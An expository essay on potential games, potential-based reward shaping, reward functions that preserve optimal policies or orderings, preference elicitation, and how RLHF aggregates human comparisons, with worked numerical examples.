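In some games, the maximum of a single function is an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced these potential games in 1996. A potential function P gives a number to each combination of strategies. In the exact version, as defined by Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, when one player switches strategy and the others do not, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

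u(a, o) − u(b, o) = P(a, o) − P(b, o).

If the potential function P is at its maximum, no player can raise it by changing only their own strategy, so no player can raise their own payoff that way either. Every maximiser of P is therefore an equilibrium. A standard example of a game with a potential function is traffic, where drivers choose between roads whose delays depend only on how many people use them.

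The original stag hunt has a potential P equal to 1 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. P is highest at the hare equilibrium, although both hunters would get more from hunting stag together. Both hunting stag is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone lowers P from 1 to 0. So a maximiser of P need not be the only equilibrium or the best one.

Squaring the payoffs changes the potentials of the two pure equilibria to 7 for stag and 9 for hare. Cubing the payoffs instead gives 37 for stag and 27 for hare, which moves the maximum to stag even though the pure best responses stay the same. A transformation that preserves the best response to every belief cannot move the maximum. It keeps a hunter indifferent when the other hunts stag with probability 3/4, so wrongly hunting stag must lose three times as much as wrongly hunting hare, and the potential of hare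 must be three times that of stag.

An ordinal potential game requires only that P rise when a player's switch raises that player's payoff and fall when the switch lowers it. As Yildiz notes, every improvement then raises P, so players in a finite game cannot keep improving forever, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. A weighted potential game requires more: each player's switch must change that player's payoff by a fixed positive multiple of the change in P. Morris and Ui point out that such a game is VNM-equivalent to one in which every player's payoff is P.

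Morris and Ui define a best-response potential game by replacing VNM-equivalence with best-response equivalence. *Best-response potential games* (Voorneveld, 2000) had used the name for a wider class, in which the best responses only have to match when players are certain what the others will do. The original potential of the stag hunt is still a best-response potential for the squared game in Voorneveld's sense, but not in Morris and Ui's, because the hunters are indifferent at different beliefs in the two games.

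In both senses, every maximiser of P is an equilibrium, since each player's strategy maximises P given the strategies of the others. So a pure equilibrium exists if P has a maximum. But P may fall when a player switches to a better strategy that is not a best response, so the argument about improvements now works only when players switch to best responses.

According to Morris and Ui, any result that concerns only equilibria depends only on the players' best responses. The same is true of fictitious play, a model of learning in which players respond optimally to how often the others have chosen each strategy so far. Models in which players make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would lower their payoffs more, may require full VNM-equivalence because they depend on the sizes of payoff differences.

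The joint project has the potential a + b + ab/2 − a²/2 − b²/2, whose only maximum is where both people work 2 hours. If we multiply each person's marginal payoff by one plus their own hours, the game is no longer an exact or even a weighted potential game. But the best responses stay the same, so the equilibrium is still at the maximum of the original potential. Morris and Ui use a theorem by Abraham Neyman to prove a more general result for games with a smooth, strictly concave potential. After any such change to the marginal payoffs, the maximiser of the original potential is still the only equilibrium, even if the players can coordinate their choices through a shared random signal.

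## Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The players in these games choose only once. Many decisions come in sequence, with a reward at each step. Changing one reward can then alter which action is best several steps earlier.

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in a situation s, such as a robot's position in a room, and takes an action a. (The literature calls s a state, meaning a passing condition rather than a complete way the world could be.) The next situation s′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent gets a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … add up to a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is its expected return. In every situation, an optimal policy takes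 only actions that give the highest expected return from there onward. The environment is everything in the model except the rewards and the discount.

Policies now take the place of states, so the menu is the set of all policies, and the utility of a policy is its value.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Alice, who is untrained, can train, work or rest. Training gives no reward now but leads to a skilled job that gives a reward of 10 at the next step. Working gives a reward of 1 and resting gives 0. The process ends after working, resting or the skilled job. Training is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, working 1 and resting 0.

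### Potential shaping

People who train animals or machines often add rewards for partial progress, because a learner may take a long time to reach a distant goal by chance. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple steps.

Such bonuses can change the best policy. Suppose the government pays Alice 5 for every certificate, and she can let a certificate lapse and train again. If she trains and takes the skilled job, her return is 5 + 9 = 14. If she instead keeps letting the certificate lapse and retraining for ever, she gets 5 at every second step, which adds up to 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3, so the subsidy makes it optimal never to take the job.

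Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known bugs of reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form, and give a form that avoids them. Assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each situation, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each move, the agent gains the discounted potential of the situation it enters and loses the potential of the one it leaves. Suppose being trained has a potential of 5 and every other situation has a potential of 0. Getting the certificate then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent loses 5 when it takes the skilled job or lets the certificate lapse. That loss comes one step later, so from the start it also counts as 4.5, and a cycle of training and lapsing adds nothing. Training is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9. Working and resting never involve the trained situation, so they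 are still worth 1 and 0.

The same cancellation happens on every path. Along the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the shaping terms add

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and the path never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes every return by −Φ(s₀), which no policy can affect because it depends only on where the path starts.

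This preserves the difference in value between any two policies, not just the optimum, so a policy that is nearly optimal before shaping is nearly optimal afterwards, as *Reward Shaping* points out. The notes also credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, called the transformation method.

Shaping does change the course of learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that giving a learner shaping rewards leads to the same updates as omitting them and basing its initial estimates of the actions' values on the potential. The potential is in effect a hint about which situations are promising, and a bad hint can slow the learner down but cannot change which policy is best.

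The guarantee holds only for comparisons from the same start. Without shaping, someone who starts trained can expect 10 and someone who starts untrained can expect 9. Shaping with a potential of 5 on being trained changes these values to 5 and 9, so the better start looks worse. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves a general result for processes that never end: shaping preserves the ranking of all probability distributions over paths if and only if those distributions have the same distribution of starting situations.

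### Why other bonuses are unsafe

Ng and colleagues also prove that if we know nothing about the environment, any bonus not of this form may make a suboptimal policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this rescales the whole reward function rather than adding a bonus fixed in advance.

The converse concerns bonuses that have to work for any original reward. A particular reward R can be added to itself without changing the best policy, because this only doubles every reward, even though R is usually not a shaping term. But if a designer fixes the bonus F = R without knowing the original reward, the original might be −R/2. Adding F would then give R/2 and reverse the ranking of all policies.

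A short argument shows why only potentials pass. Suppose the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, and every policy must still be optimal after we add F, so F has to give all policies the same value. If F had different totals along two paths from the same situation, some environment would let the agent choose between them. So the total from s must be a single number G(s), whichever path the agent follows. Splitting off the first step gives

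G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′), and so F(s, a, s′) = G(s) − γG(s′).

This is the shaping formula with Φ = −G. The zero reward plays the same role here as the constant utility function did in the argument that the same function must work for every state.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare these bonuses to conservative forces in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. They also weaken an assumption of the 1999 proof, which allows for every conceivable transition, including jumps between distant places. We often know more than that, for example that a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, even if we are unsure where the walls are. They prove that potential shaping is still the only safe bonus, provided the possible transitions include "distinguishing actions". This means that if a situation might lead to either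 of two others, there must be different actions that might lead to them, so that in some environment the agent controls which one it reaches.

Without that condition, other bonuses can also leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose every path begins with a coin toss, only one action is available at that point, and both results lead to the same later situations. A bonus of 1 for heads then doesn't affect any choice. But no potential produces this bonus, because heads and tails have the same future and would need the same potential.

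Designers can also let the potential depend on time or on the action, and Jenner and colleagues rederive both extensions from their analogy with physics. Exploration bonuses, or intrinsic motivation, are harder to handle because they can easily make a suboptimal policy optimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) is an attempt to construct additional rewards that provably cannot do this.

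### When the environment is known

If we know the environment and the original reward, we can change the rewards much more freely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe everything that is then allowed. A new reward R′ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R if some function Ψ satisfies

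E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every situation s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under the original R.

S′ is the random next situation, and E averages over it using the environment's probabilities. Ψ gives each situation a number, which we can think of as a proposed value for being there. The left side is the expected result of taking a, collecting the new reward and then receiving the proposed value of S′. The inequality means that no action does better than Ψ(s), and the condition on equality means that the actions that reach Ψ(s) are exactly those that were optimal before.

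Every situation has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for R′, and its only solution is the optimal value function of R′, which gives the highest achievable value from each situation. Ψ is therefore that function, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones under R′. By construction, these are also the optimal actions under R.

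Conversely, if R and R′ have the same optimal actions in every state, the condition holds with Ψ equal to the optimal value function of R′. So the class contains exactly the reward functions that have the same optimal policies as R.

Suppose we change the reward for working while Alice is untrained from 1 to −50. Training, working and resting are then worth 9, −50 and 0. She should still train, but working is now far worse than resting, whereas before it was better. The inequality holds with Ψ equal to 9 when she is untrained, 10 when she is trained and 0 at the end. Training gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which equals Ψ when she is untrained, while working gives −50 and resting gives 0, which are both less. No potential could have produced this change, because working and resting both take her from untrained to the end, so shaping would have added the same amount to both.

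We can separate the part of the change that is shaping from the part that is not. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a normal form for decision processes, which we get by using the optimal value function itself as the potential. No reward is then positive. In the example, the rewards for training, working and resting become

- 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0,
- 1 + 0 − 9 = −8,
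- 0 + 0 − 9 = −9,

and the reward for the skilled job becomes 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Each number is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards, so an optimal policy takes only actions with a 0. After the change to −50, the numbers for the three first actions are 0, −59 and −9.

An optimality-preserving transformation can replace −8 and −9 with any two negative numbers and then apply any shaping. A max-preserving transformation has the same freedom with the states below the best one, and the same weakness. If training is no longer available, Alice should work, but someone relying on the altered rewards would tell her to rest.

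The match with max-preserving transformations is not quite exact, because the inequality also covers situations the agent never reaches. Suppose working led to a further choice instead of ending the process. A policy that always trains would never face that choice, so it would have the highest possible value from the start even if it specified a bad choice there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) does not count such a policy as optimal.

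If we care only about the value from the start, any actions can reach equality in situations that the best policies never visit. Skalse and colleagues define this looser class of reward changes to describe what we could infer from watching an optimal agent, since we never see what it would do in those situations. The class contains exactly the reward changes that are max-preserving on the set of policies.

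### The same optimum or the same ordering

Skalse and Abate give two characterisations for a fixed environment and discount, assuming finitely many situations and actions:

- Two reward functions have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation.
- Two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if we can get from one to the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution.

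S′-redistribution changes how an action's reward depends on what happens next but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Suppose a day at work is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and pays 1 in both cases. Paying 51 for a busy day and −49 for a quiet one would be a redistribution, since the average is still 1. Rewards for impossible transitions can change in any way.

The table shows what several changes do to the values of Alice's three first actions.

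| Rewards | Train | Work | Rest | Same optimal policies | Same order of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 9 | 1 | 0 | | |
| potential of 5 on being trained | 9 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| potential of 5 on being trained or untrained | 4 | −4 | −5 | yes | yes |
| all rewards doubled | 18 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| work pays 51 or −49 | 9 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| work pays 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | yes | no |
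| work pays −50 | 9 | −50 | 0 | yes | no |
| work pays 11 | 9 | 11 | 0 | no | no |

In the row where work has a reward of 2, training is still better than working and working is still better than resting, but working compares differently with some randomised policies. If Alice trains with probability 1/6 and otherwise rests, the policy is worth 9/6 = 1.5. That is better than working if the reward for work is 1 and worse if it is 2.

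Gambles between states fixed the scale of a utility function in the same way, but here nobody has to offer the gambles, because randomised policies already contain them. To extend the argument to longer problems, Skalse and Abate describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the expected number of times the policy makes each transition, with later times discounted. If Alice trains, the list has a 1 for getting the certificate, a 0.9 for the skilled job and a 0 for everything else she might have done before the end. The value of a policy is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition.

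Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. An average of two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, so policies mix as lotteries do. By the uniqueness result for expected utility, if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, their values J and J′ satisfy J′ = aJ + b for some positive a. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes a, and shaping changes b. Redistribution leaves every policy's value unchanged, as does shaping if the potential is zero in every possible starting state.

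Redistribution no longer belongs on the list if we compare lotteries over whole paths instead of policies. Alice cannot choose a busy day over a quiet one, but if she could, she would care a great deal whether their rewards were 1 each or 51 and −49. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all such lotteries determine the rewards for reachable transitions, up to multiplication by a positive constant and shaping with a potential that is the same at every possible starting state.

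Randomisation also removes the difference between order-preserving and strictly monotonic transformations. Skalse and Abate cite an earlier result that if two reward functions never rank a pair of policies in strictly opposite ways, then either both put all policies in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same value. A new reward function therefore cannot break a tie between policies without also reversing a strict preference, unless all policies were originally tied.

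For example, suppose the reward for work is 0, so working and resting tie, and we break the tie by raising the reward for work to 0.01. A policy that trains with probability 0.001 and otherwise rests is worth 0.009, so it was better than working before the change and is worse after it.

According to Skalse and Abate, the optimal policies are guaranteed to determine how all other policies rank only if there is a single situation with two actions. A policy is then just the probability of taking the better action, and a higher probability is better. In every larger problem, some pair of reward functions has the same optimal policies but ranks the other policies differently. The optimal policies can still determine the ranking for particular rewards. For instance, if two of three actions in a single situation tie for best, policies rank by how rarely they take the third.

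Most reward functions that share an optimal policy differ on other policies, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. This matters for a learner that stops before it reaches the optimum. If Alice works with probability 0.1 and otherwise trains, she loses 0.8 compared with the best policy under the original rewards, and 5.9 if the reward for work is −50.

### Moving to another environment

Redistribution depends on the environment's probabilities, so it can alter the best policy when they change. Suppose the probability of a busy day rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If work gives a reward of 1 on both kinds of day, it is still worth 1. If it gives 51 on a busy day and −49 on a quiet one, it is now worth 0.6 × 51 − 0.4 × 49 = 11, which is more than the 9 from training. The two reward functions therefore have different optimal policies in the new environment, even though they gave every policy the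 same value in the old one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to any extent. For any reward function and any two environments with the same situations and actions, the rewards can be redistributed in a way that is harmless in the first environment but gives each action in each situation any chosen expected reward in the second, wherever the two environments' probabilities differ.

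The proof needs only two linear equations for each action. The rewards for the possible next situations, weighted by the old probabilities, must add up to the old expected reward. Weighted by the new probabilities, they must add up to the target. Since two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, the equations always have a solution. For work, with rewards x on a busy day and y on a quiet one, they are

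0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 11,

and the solution is x = 51 and y = −49.

Making the environments more alike does not help. If the probability of a busy day rises only to 0.501, rewards of 5,001 and −4,999 have the same effect. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both put all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. They show that if the new environment differs from the old one at all, then for every reward function, the rewards related to it by redistribution in the old environment include pairs whose distance in the new one is arbitrarily close to 1. Intuitively, a huge reward on one affected transition can outweigh everything else, and we can choose its sign.

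This conclusion is much weaker if the size of rewards is limited. If the rewards for busy and quiet days can differ by at most 20, changing the probabilities by 0.1 changes the expected reward for work by at most 2. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether we have a reason, from outside the original environment, to rule out extreme rewards.

The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the next situation. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution is impossible if a reward can depend only on the current situation and the action. That removes this obstacle to transfer, but knowing which policies were optimal before the environment changed is still not enough to find the optimal ones afterward. Suppose training now succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise ends the process with no reward. Training is then worth 0.9, so Alice should work if the reward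 for working is 1, but train if it is −50. Both reward functions depend only on the action, and they had the same optimal policies when training always succeeded.

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the discount changes, because the terms cancel only if the γ in the formula is the agent's discount. If the formula uses γ = 0.9 and being trained has a potential of −20, getting the certificate gives a reward of −18 and the skilled job gives 30. With a discount of 0.9, training is worth −18 + 27 = 9. With a discount of 0.5, it is worth −18 + 15 = −3, and Alice should work. Under the original rewards, training would be worth 5 at that discount and would still be best.

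Skalse and Abate prove that shaping can cause such disagreements for any two different discounts, unless actions don't affect what happens next. As with redistribution, the distance between the reward functions can come arbitrarily close to 1. If the discount stays the same, shaping the reward or multiplying it by a positive number preserves the order of all policies in every environment.

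## How much must be known to locate the best state

The results so far compare utility functions that someone has already written down. Usually nobody has, and we learn about a person's utility by asking them to make choices. How many questions we need depends on whether we want to know some fact about the best state, the best state itself, or the whole utility function.

Suppose a person has 16 options, no two of them equally good, and can compare any pair without error. Finding the best option takes 15 comparisons. Each comparison produces one loser, and every option except the best has to lose at least once, since an option that has never lost could still be the best. Fifteen comparisons are also enough, because the person can compare the winner of each one with the next untried option.

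Ranking all 16 options takes at least 45 comparisons. There are 16! possible rankings, about 20.9 trillion, but 44 comparisons with two possible answers each can distinguish at most 2⁴⁴ of them, about 17.6 trillion.

A scale also requires choices involving gambles to find the matching probability p for each of the 14 options between the best and the worst. If each choice halves the range in which p can lie, ten choices per option narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. That adds 140 comparisons to those needed for the ranking, and p is still only approximate.

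Establishing a fact about the best option can take fewer comparisons than finding that option. Suppose four of the 16 options have every unmentioned feature at its lower bound. Minimal Balance, which concerns only where the best options lie, holds if none of these four is best. Four comparisons can show this if each of the four loses one, and they leave open which of the other 12 is best. Showing that Minimal Balance fails takes at least 12 comparisons, because each of the other 12 options must lose one.

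The order of comparisons matters if the best option might later become unavailable. In a four-round knockout tournament among 16 options, the second-best option can only have lost to the best, so it is one of the four options that the best one beat. Three more comparisons among those four will find it.

### Questions that stop at the optimum

A choice between two options often gives information about the others, which the count of 15 leaves out. Suppose true utility is again x + wy, for happiness x and beauty y, but we do not know w, and each of 16 feasible states is best for some range of w. If we order the states by beauty, a choice between the middle two shows which half contains the best one, so four questions are enough.

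Craig Boutilier and co-authors developed minimax-regret elicitation, a way to choose such questions. The regret of an option is the true utility of the best feasible option minus the true utility of the option itself. For each option, we work out the largest regret consistent with the answers so far, and we provisionally pick the option where this number is smallest. If the number is still too large, we ask another question.

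The table applies this to three states from the happiness and beauty example, with w somewhere between 0 and 2.

| State | Utility | Largest regret if w is 0 to 2 | Largest regret if w is 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 5.75 | 1.75 |
| (4, 2) | 4 + 2w | 2 | 0.25 |
| (2, 4) | 2 + 4w | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The provisional choice is (4, 2). If w were 2, (2, 4) would be best and the regret of choosing (4, 2) would be 2, so we ask the person to compare these two states. If they prefer (2, 4), then w is at least 1 and (2, 4) is best for every remaining value of w. If they prefer (4, 2), its largest possible regret falls to 0.25. We can accept that regret or ask them to compare (4, 2) with (4.25, 0). If they prefer (4, 2) again, its regret is zero and the search is over, although w could still be anything from 0.125 to 1.

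Stopping at a regret of zero requires knowing only where the optimum is, but stopping at a regret of 0.25 also requires judging that 0.25 is small. That judgment makes sense only on a fixed scale, which here is the value of a unit of happiness.

The same approach works for sequential decisions. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it must learn by asking for ratings. The robot has four moves, and only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

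Their method keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws reward functions from this distribution and computes an optimal policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty most.

In the food example, the cherry cancels out of the difference. If the beliefs about the apple and the corn are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers that to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then lowers it to 0, but a rating of the cherry alone leaves it at 2. Working with differences in value also avoids asking questions to decide between two policies that are almost equally good.

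Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts. In one task, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the method was limited to 20 questions. For a swimming robot, the resulting policy had a regret of 2.4. Random questions led to a regret of 11.8, and questions chosen to learn the rewards as accurately as possible led to 13.3. For a robot called Ant, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The better policies did not always come with a more accurate reward function overall.

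The method asked fewer questions but took more computing time, about 40 hours per run compared with two or three for the simpler methods. The savings in questions also varied by task. In a driving simulator, the method barely improved on learning all the rewards, and in a few standard robot tasks it did worse than asking random questions. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model learned this way may not be the best one for other environments.

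### When ambiguous data are good enough

Skalse and colleagues offer a general test of whether data suffice for a purpose. Let f(R) be the data that a source would produce, given unlimited time, if the true reward function were R. Let g(R) be what we want to compute, such as the set of optimal policies. The source is good enough if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

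When only the location of the optimum matters, the data may leave the reward function ambiguous without affecting the result. For example, observing an agent that sometimes takes each of its optimal actions in every situation determines the reward function up to an optimality-preserving transformation, which is just enough to compute the optimal policies in the same environment.

The test also shows when two sources of data complement each other. Some potential shaping can change the value of each action in each situation but not the total reward of any complete path, while redistribution can change the totals but not the values. Someone with both kinds of data can therefore rule out more reward functions than someone with only one.

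If the environment is fixed, most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues study are enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons between paths are an exception when the environment involves chance, because a ranking of paths does not determine which gamble is better. Suppose Alice can take a safe job or join a start-up that is equally likely to succeed, with a return of 10, or fail, with a return of 0. She should take the safe job if it is worth 6 and join the start-up if it is worth 4, but she ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

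How much comparisons between fragments of paths reveal about the rewards depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments these comparisons determine the rewards up to a common factor, while in others any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero leaves the comparisons unchanged.

Comparisons with errors can reveal more. A common model assumes that someone picks the first of two paths, with returns G₁ and G₂, with probability

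1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 0.5, Alice's answers have these frequencies:

| Answer | Safe job worth 6 | Safe job worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| success over safe job | 88% | 95% |
| safe job over failure | 95% | 88% |

The two cases now look different. We can also calculate the difference in returns from the odds, because the logarithm of the odds equals β times that difference. Odds of 88.1 to 11.9 have a logarithm of 2, so with β = 0.5 the difference is 4. Even without knowing β, we could tell which choice is better for Alice from the ratio between the two differences.

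This depends on asking about the same pair many times and on having the right model of errors. If Alice picked the worse path 10% of the time however much better the other was, we could learn only her ranking from the frequencies. Skalse and Abate doubt that any simple model of behaviour is fully correct, because people don't discount the future or treat risk as the standard models assume. If we tried to learn the model of behaviour along with the reward, a method that prefers simple explanations would always find degenerate solutions among the simplest, according to a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite.

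### Adding several people's utilities

If the best option is the one with the highest total utility for several people, knowing each person's ranking may not be enough to find it. In the table, Ann and Ben have the same utilities and always rank A above B above C. Carol always ranks them in the reverse order.

| Ann and Ben, each (A, B, C) | Carol (A, B, C) | Totals | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 10 | 20, 27, 10 | B |
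| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 10 | 20, 3, 10 | A |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 10 | 4, 3, 10 | C |

Each person's utilities change from row to row by an order-preserving transformation, yet any of the three options can come out best. Transformations that must preserve only each person's favourite are even less restricted.

Knowing each person's choices between gambles would not be enough to identify the best option either, because those choices don't fix the unit of each person's utility. If we triple Carol's utilities in the second row, her choices stay the same, but the totals become 20, 5 and 30, and the best option changes from A to C. Tewolde's argument about games applies here, with people in place of the opponent's strategies. If we transform each person's utilities separately, the option with the highest total is guaranteed to stay the same only if every transformation has the form au + b, where a is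 the same for everyone but b can differ.

Neth sets this problem aside by assuming that, where the features of a state are different people's well-being, we already know how to compare them. The assumption is unnecessary if everybody has the same favourite state, because that state has the highest total whatever the units.

### Comparing parts instead of whole options

Fifteen error-free comparisons were enough to find the best of 16 options, but three complete rankings were not enough to find the best of three, because Ann, Ben and Carol each compare the options only by their own part of the total. Developers of language models have the same problem across prompts as well as across people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward function to their choices and trains the model to produce responses with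 high rewards.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons of responses to the same prompt alone. They consider two models that differ on two prompts, each giving the better response to one. Two developers could agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would select the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model.

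In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other improves two answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better.

Comparisons between whole models would identify the best one, and the theorem does not apply to them. The obstacle is the time they take, which Whitfill and Slocum think might be weeks for a person deciding between two chatbots. Comparing responses prompt by prompt is also enough if one model gives the better response every time.

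The frequency of errors supplied the missing scale for Alice, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that it could not do so here. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and about as many would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, although the stakes are higher in the medical case. Most data sets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so they contain no frequencies.

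Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs, and each answer took people about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

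In full-scale training, the models trained with and without payments picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1% of the time). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On questions of style, the model trained with payments did worse, scoring 55.6% compared with 66.7%. We would expect this if payments shift effort towards the cases people care about most.

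The payments were hypothetical, however, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same. To put everyone on a common scale, it also divides each person's answers by their spread. Whitfill and Slocum justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of one preference's rewards by a constant changes nothing. That holds for the single developer whose preferences their theory describes, but rescaling one of several people's utilities can change the total, as tripling Carol's did.

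### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the wrong choice can be, which an impossibility theorem does not show. They use distortion, an idea from voting theory. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces.

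Without assumptions about utility, this ratio has no useful limit. In the third row of the table, C could be worth 1,000 to Carol without changing any ranking. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), every rule that picks a winner without randomising then has unbounded distortion. With many voters, the best randomised rule is to draw a candidate at random and ignore the votes.

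Gölz and colleagues therefore assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users make errors as in Alice's case, all with the same β. Each user answers only one question, so the frequencies combine answers from people with different utilities.

An example in the style of their proof shows how this hides the best response. Let β be 5, and suppose 19.9% of users assign utility 1 to response a and 0 to every other response, while the remaining users assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other response. The first group chooses a 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses it 37.8% of the time, so overall a wins half its comparisons. Every user is indifferent among the other responses, so comparisons between them also split evenly. If there are many responses, no method can find the best one much better than by guessing, even though a has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others has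 0.080.

The ratio here is about 2.5. In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and 1.08 for β = 1. The bound rises with β because people who make fewer errors reveal less about how strongly they feel.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It chooses a random mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. To see why this limits the loss, let ℓ be the amount by which 1/(1 + e^(−β)) exceeds 1/2, divided by β. For any utilities between 0 and 1, the probability that a user picks response x over response y exceeds 1/2 by at most

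β(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)).

The chosen mix wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy. Averaging over users and responses therefore gives 0 ≤ U/4 − ℓU*, where U and U* are the average utilities of the chosen mix and the best policy, respectively. So U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound.

Standard RLHF can do worse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an unrestricted reward function fitted to comparisons ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn one, which is the Borda count from voting theory. The worst-case distortion of this ranking is at least about β when β is large, and grows no faster than β².

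The loss can be much larger if training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. Another example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof has three responses, a, b and c, again with β = 5. For 3% of users, b is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. For the remaining 97%, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.2 and b is worth 0.

Suppose people see c 150 times as often as a or b. The reward function then depends almost entirely on comparisons with c, and b beats c 3.6% of the time while a beats it 3.2% of the time. The reward function correctly ranks c first, but it ranks b above a, even though a's average utility is 0.194 and b's is only 0.03. If the original model almost never produces c and training cannot change that, RLHF moves the model towards b. The reward function therefore has the right maximiser over all three responses but the wrong one over a and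 b, the only two that are really available.

All these ratios depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. If we add 1 to every utility in the example with the hidden response, nobody's choices change, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.11. Distortion therefore needs utilities on a ratio scale, which is more than expected utility provides. Using the same β for every user also puts their utilities in a shared unit, so in this model a user who answers carelessly looks the same as one who does not care much.

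### Asking for more, or serving people separately

Several groups have tried to reduce the loss by collecting more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions about utilities, to recover how preferences vary across the population. Other results use choices of the best of three instead of pairwise comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that extra answers help only some methods, because their lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other by majority vote. In their construction, such a response can have the highest average utility.

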